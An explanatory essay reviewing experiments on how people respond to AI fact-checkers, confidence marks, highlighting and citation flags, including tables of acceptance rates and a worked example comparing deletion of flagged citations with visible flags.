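People may follow a checker's verdict instead of using it as a reason to look more closely. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 162 people, who judged answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation that the instructions attributed to a different AI checking the answer.

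The published averages for accuracy and acceptance imply how often each group accepted right and wrong answers. The last column treats a reader's acceptance like a pass from a checker:

| What readers could see | Seconds per correct judgment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Signal value of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 | 91% | 26% | 3.5 |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 84% | 19% | 4.4 |
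| AI check | 25 | 98% | 60% | 1.6 |

The AI check more than doubled the share of wrong answers that people accepted. They also accepted more right answers, so their overall accuracy fell only from 86% to 81%, which wasn't a significant change. They were just as confident in their judgments as the other groups. They also had more trust in the AI that had produced the answers, although nothing about it had changed.

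The checker in this experiment was unusually lenient because Irons and colleagues had prompted it to justify each answer, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong. A more accurate checker would mislead fewer people. The experiment mainly shows how badly false passes can mislead readers who think the checker is impartial.

Warren and colleagues tested smaller cues on 5,151 people. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or a drug dose. The answer was right or wrong, and most people also saw a mark of high or low confidence, which the researchers had assigned regardless of accuracy. On a 5-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by almost exactly the same amount.

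The marks had about the same effect on right answers as on wrong ones. Marks that were always correct would double the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers to about 0.3 points, and marks that were always incorrect would close it. Even 0.3 points is small, given that some participants saw confidence figures of 85% or 30%, which should lead to very different beliefs.

Part of the problem may be that people disagree about what confidence means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant how closely the answer followed its source. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified" and saw no need to check again.

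Correct verdicts can help readers when they come from a better tool. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), a live fact-checking chatbot that participants could question about recent headlines improved their judgments. An earlier experiment by DeVerna and colleagues (2024), which used screenshots of ChatGPT without web search, found no significant improvement. In both experiments, however, wrong verdicts significantly changed what people believed. Readers therefore don't seem to resist wrong verdicts any better when they have a better tool, although it gives them fewer.

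Showing readers evidence may be safer than showing them a verdict. In the table, people who saw three paragraphs accepted the fewest wrong answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources made them rely less on incorrect ones.

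When an answer was a list or a summary, participants in the study by Irons and colleagues did best with the whole article, though its advantage over the three extracted paragraphs wasn't statistically significant. The extracts may have left out information participants needed.

People do use evidence when it is easy to reach and the task calls for it. *Show me the evidence* (2026) asked non-experts to decide whether to rely on an AI's verdict about a claim. They saw the verdict and how certain the AI was, and could open the evidence with one click. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this study, reports that they relied on the evidence whether the AI was right or wrong. They also tried to guess how reliable the sources were, although the researchers had removed the sources' names. Someone asking a chatbot a question in passing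 has much less reason to examine the evidence this carefully.

### Claims without a flag

A checker that flags doubtful claims may lead readers to assume that all the other claims passed its check. None of these experiments measured whether readers trust an unflagged false claim more than they would without a checker, so the size of this effect is unknown.

*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) compared six ways of displaying factuality scores, and all six raised trust in the model that had written the answer. Trust rose among people who had first thought the answer inaccurate and fell among those who had thought it accurate. Readers seem to have corrected their first impressions, but the change could partly be regression to the mean, because people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more typical one the next time.

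One way around the problem is to mark everything. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), 208 participants preferred a design that coloured every phrase by its factuality score. They also thought it made answers easier to check, but the researchers did not measure how many errors participants found.

Colours can also lower trust overall. In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting text by the model's certainty reduced trust by 0.16 points, even when some of the text was green to mark high certainty. People also spent about five seconds less on each question, so the colours didn't make them look more carefully.

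A mark of approval may carry very little information. *HoT* (2025) describes a method that has a model highlight the facts from the question that it uses in its answer. The researchers worried that the highlights could lead people to accept wrong answers, so they had another model rate each highlight. It gave high confidence to 79.2% of highlights in right answers and 73.0% in wrong answers, a likelihood ratio of only 1.08. Low confidence was more informative, as it was 2.3 times as common in wrong answers. It would make more sense for a tool like this to show only the warnings, but that leaves all the other text unflagged.

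### Informing readers or removing bad citations

A checker can also run before anyone sees the output, for example when a conference screens its papers or a generator replaces its broken links. This works even if readers never click on anything.

Suppose that 70 of 100 citations are good, and that a checker catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones. If the program deletes everything it flags, 63 good citations and 3 bad ones remain, so 95% are good. If it only displays the flags and readers act on half of them, they accept about 66 good citations and 16 bad ones, so 80% are good. If they act on a tenth of the flags, 72% of the citations they accept are good, barely more than the 70% with no checker.

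But deletion also removes 7 good citations, whereas a visible flag lets a reader who knows the subject overrule the checker when it is wrong. Visible flags also show readers how often the generator makes mistakes, which helps them judge the claims that no checker has tested.

In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) gave 148 people four tasks each, with answers that highlighted the doubtful parts, highlighted the reliable parts, left the doubtful parts out, or made them vague. People trusted the answers more when the doubtful parts were left out or made vague than when parts were highlighted. The extra trust is justified if the checker has removed most of the errors, but if it missed many, readers will trust the remaining errors more and have no sign that anything was wrong.

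Blocking a citation that fails an existence check seems the better choice when a generator can look for a replacement and a person can review disputed cases. A broken link is of little use to a reader, and the experiments suggest that few people will notice it. Automatic deletion is less suitable for support checks because they make more mistakes and often involve partial support. When a citation fails a support check, it would be better to have the generator revise the sentence or to show the reader the relevant passage.

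### What short experiments can't show

Most of these participants were members of the public who had little reason to care whether the answers were right. The experiment by Warren and colleagues took about six minutes, while those by Ding and colleagues and Irons and colleagues took about 17. A lawyer or doctor knows the subject better and has more to lose from a mistake. Irons and colleagues suggest that professional data curators may be less willing to accept an AI's explanation.

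Professionals do not always check more carefully, since they often work under time pressure. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed invented cases even though they had a great deal at stake. Fang and colleagues also surveyed peer reviewers about the help they wanted, and most requests were for help with finding and judging evidence rather than for a tool that does all the checking. Of the 203 respondents, 28 asked for features such as a pop-up card with details of the cited source. This fits the finding that passages are safer than verdicts, but the survey did not test how reviewers would use such a tool.

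Short experiments also give people little chance to learn how reliable a checker is. When Warren and colleagues revealed whether the chatbot had been right, the confidence marks and source labels no longer affected trust, and the answer's correctness mattered far more. Someone who uses a checker every day may gradually learn which verdicts to doubt, but only if they find out when it was wrong, and they often won't find out about misattributions.

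Errors are also more common in these experiments than in much professional work. Irons and colleagues set up their experiment so that about 30% of the answers were wrong. If only one citation in a hundred is bad, a reader may go weeks without seeing a correct flag and stop paying attention. A law firm or publisher could test this by showing a checker's verdicts on a random half of its drafts for several months, then having people who don't know which drafts had verdicts count the bad citations in the final versions.
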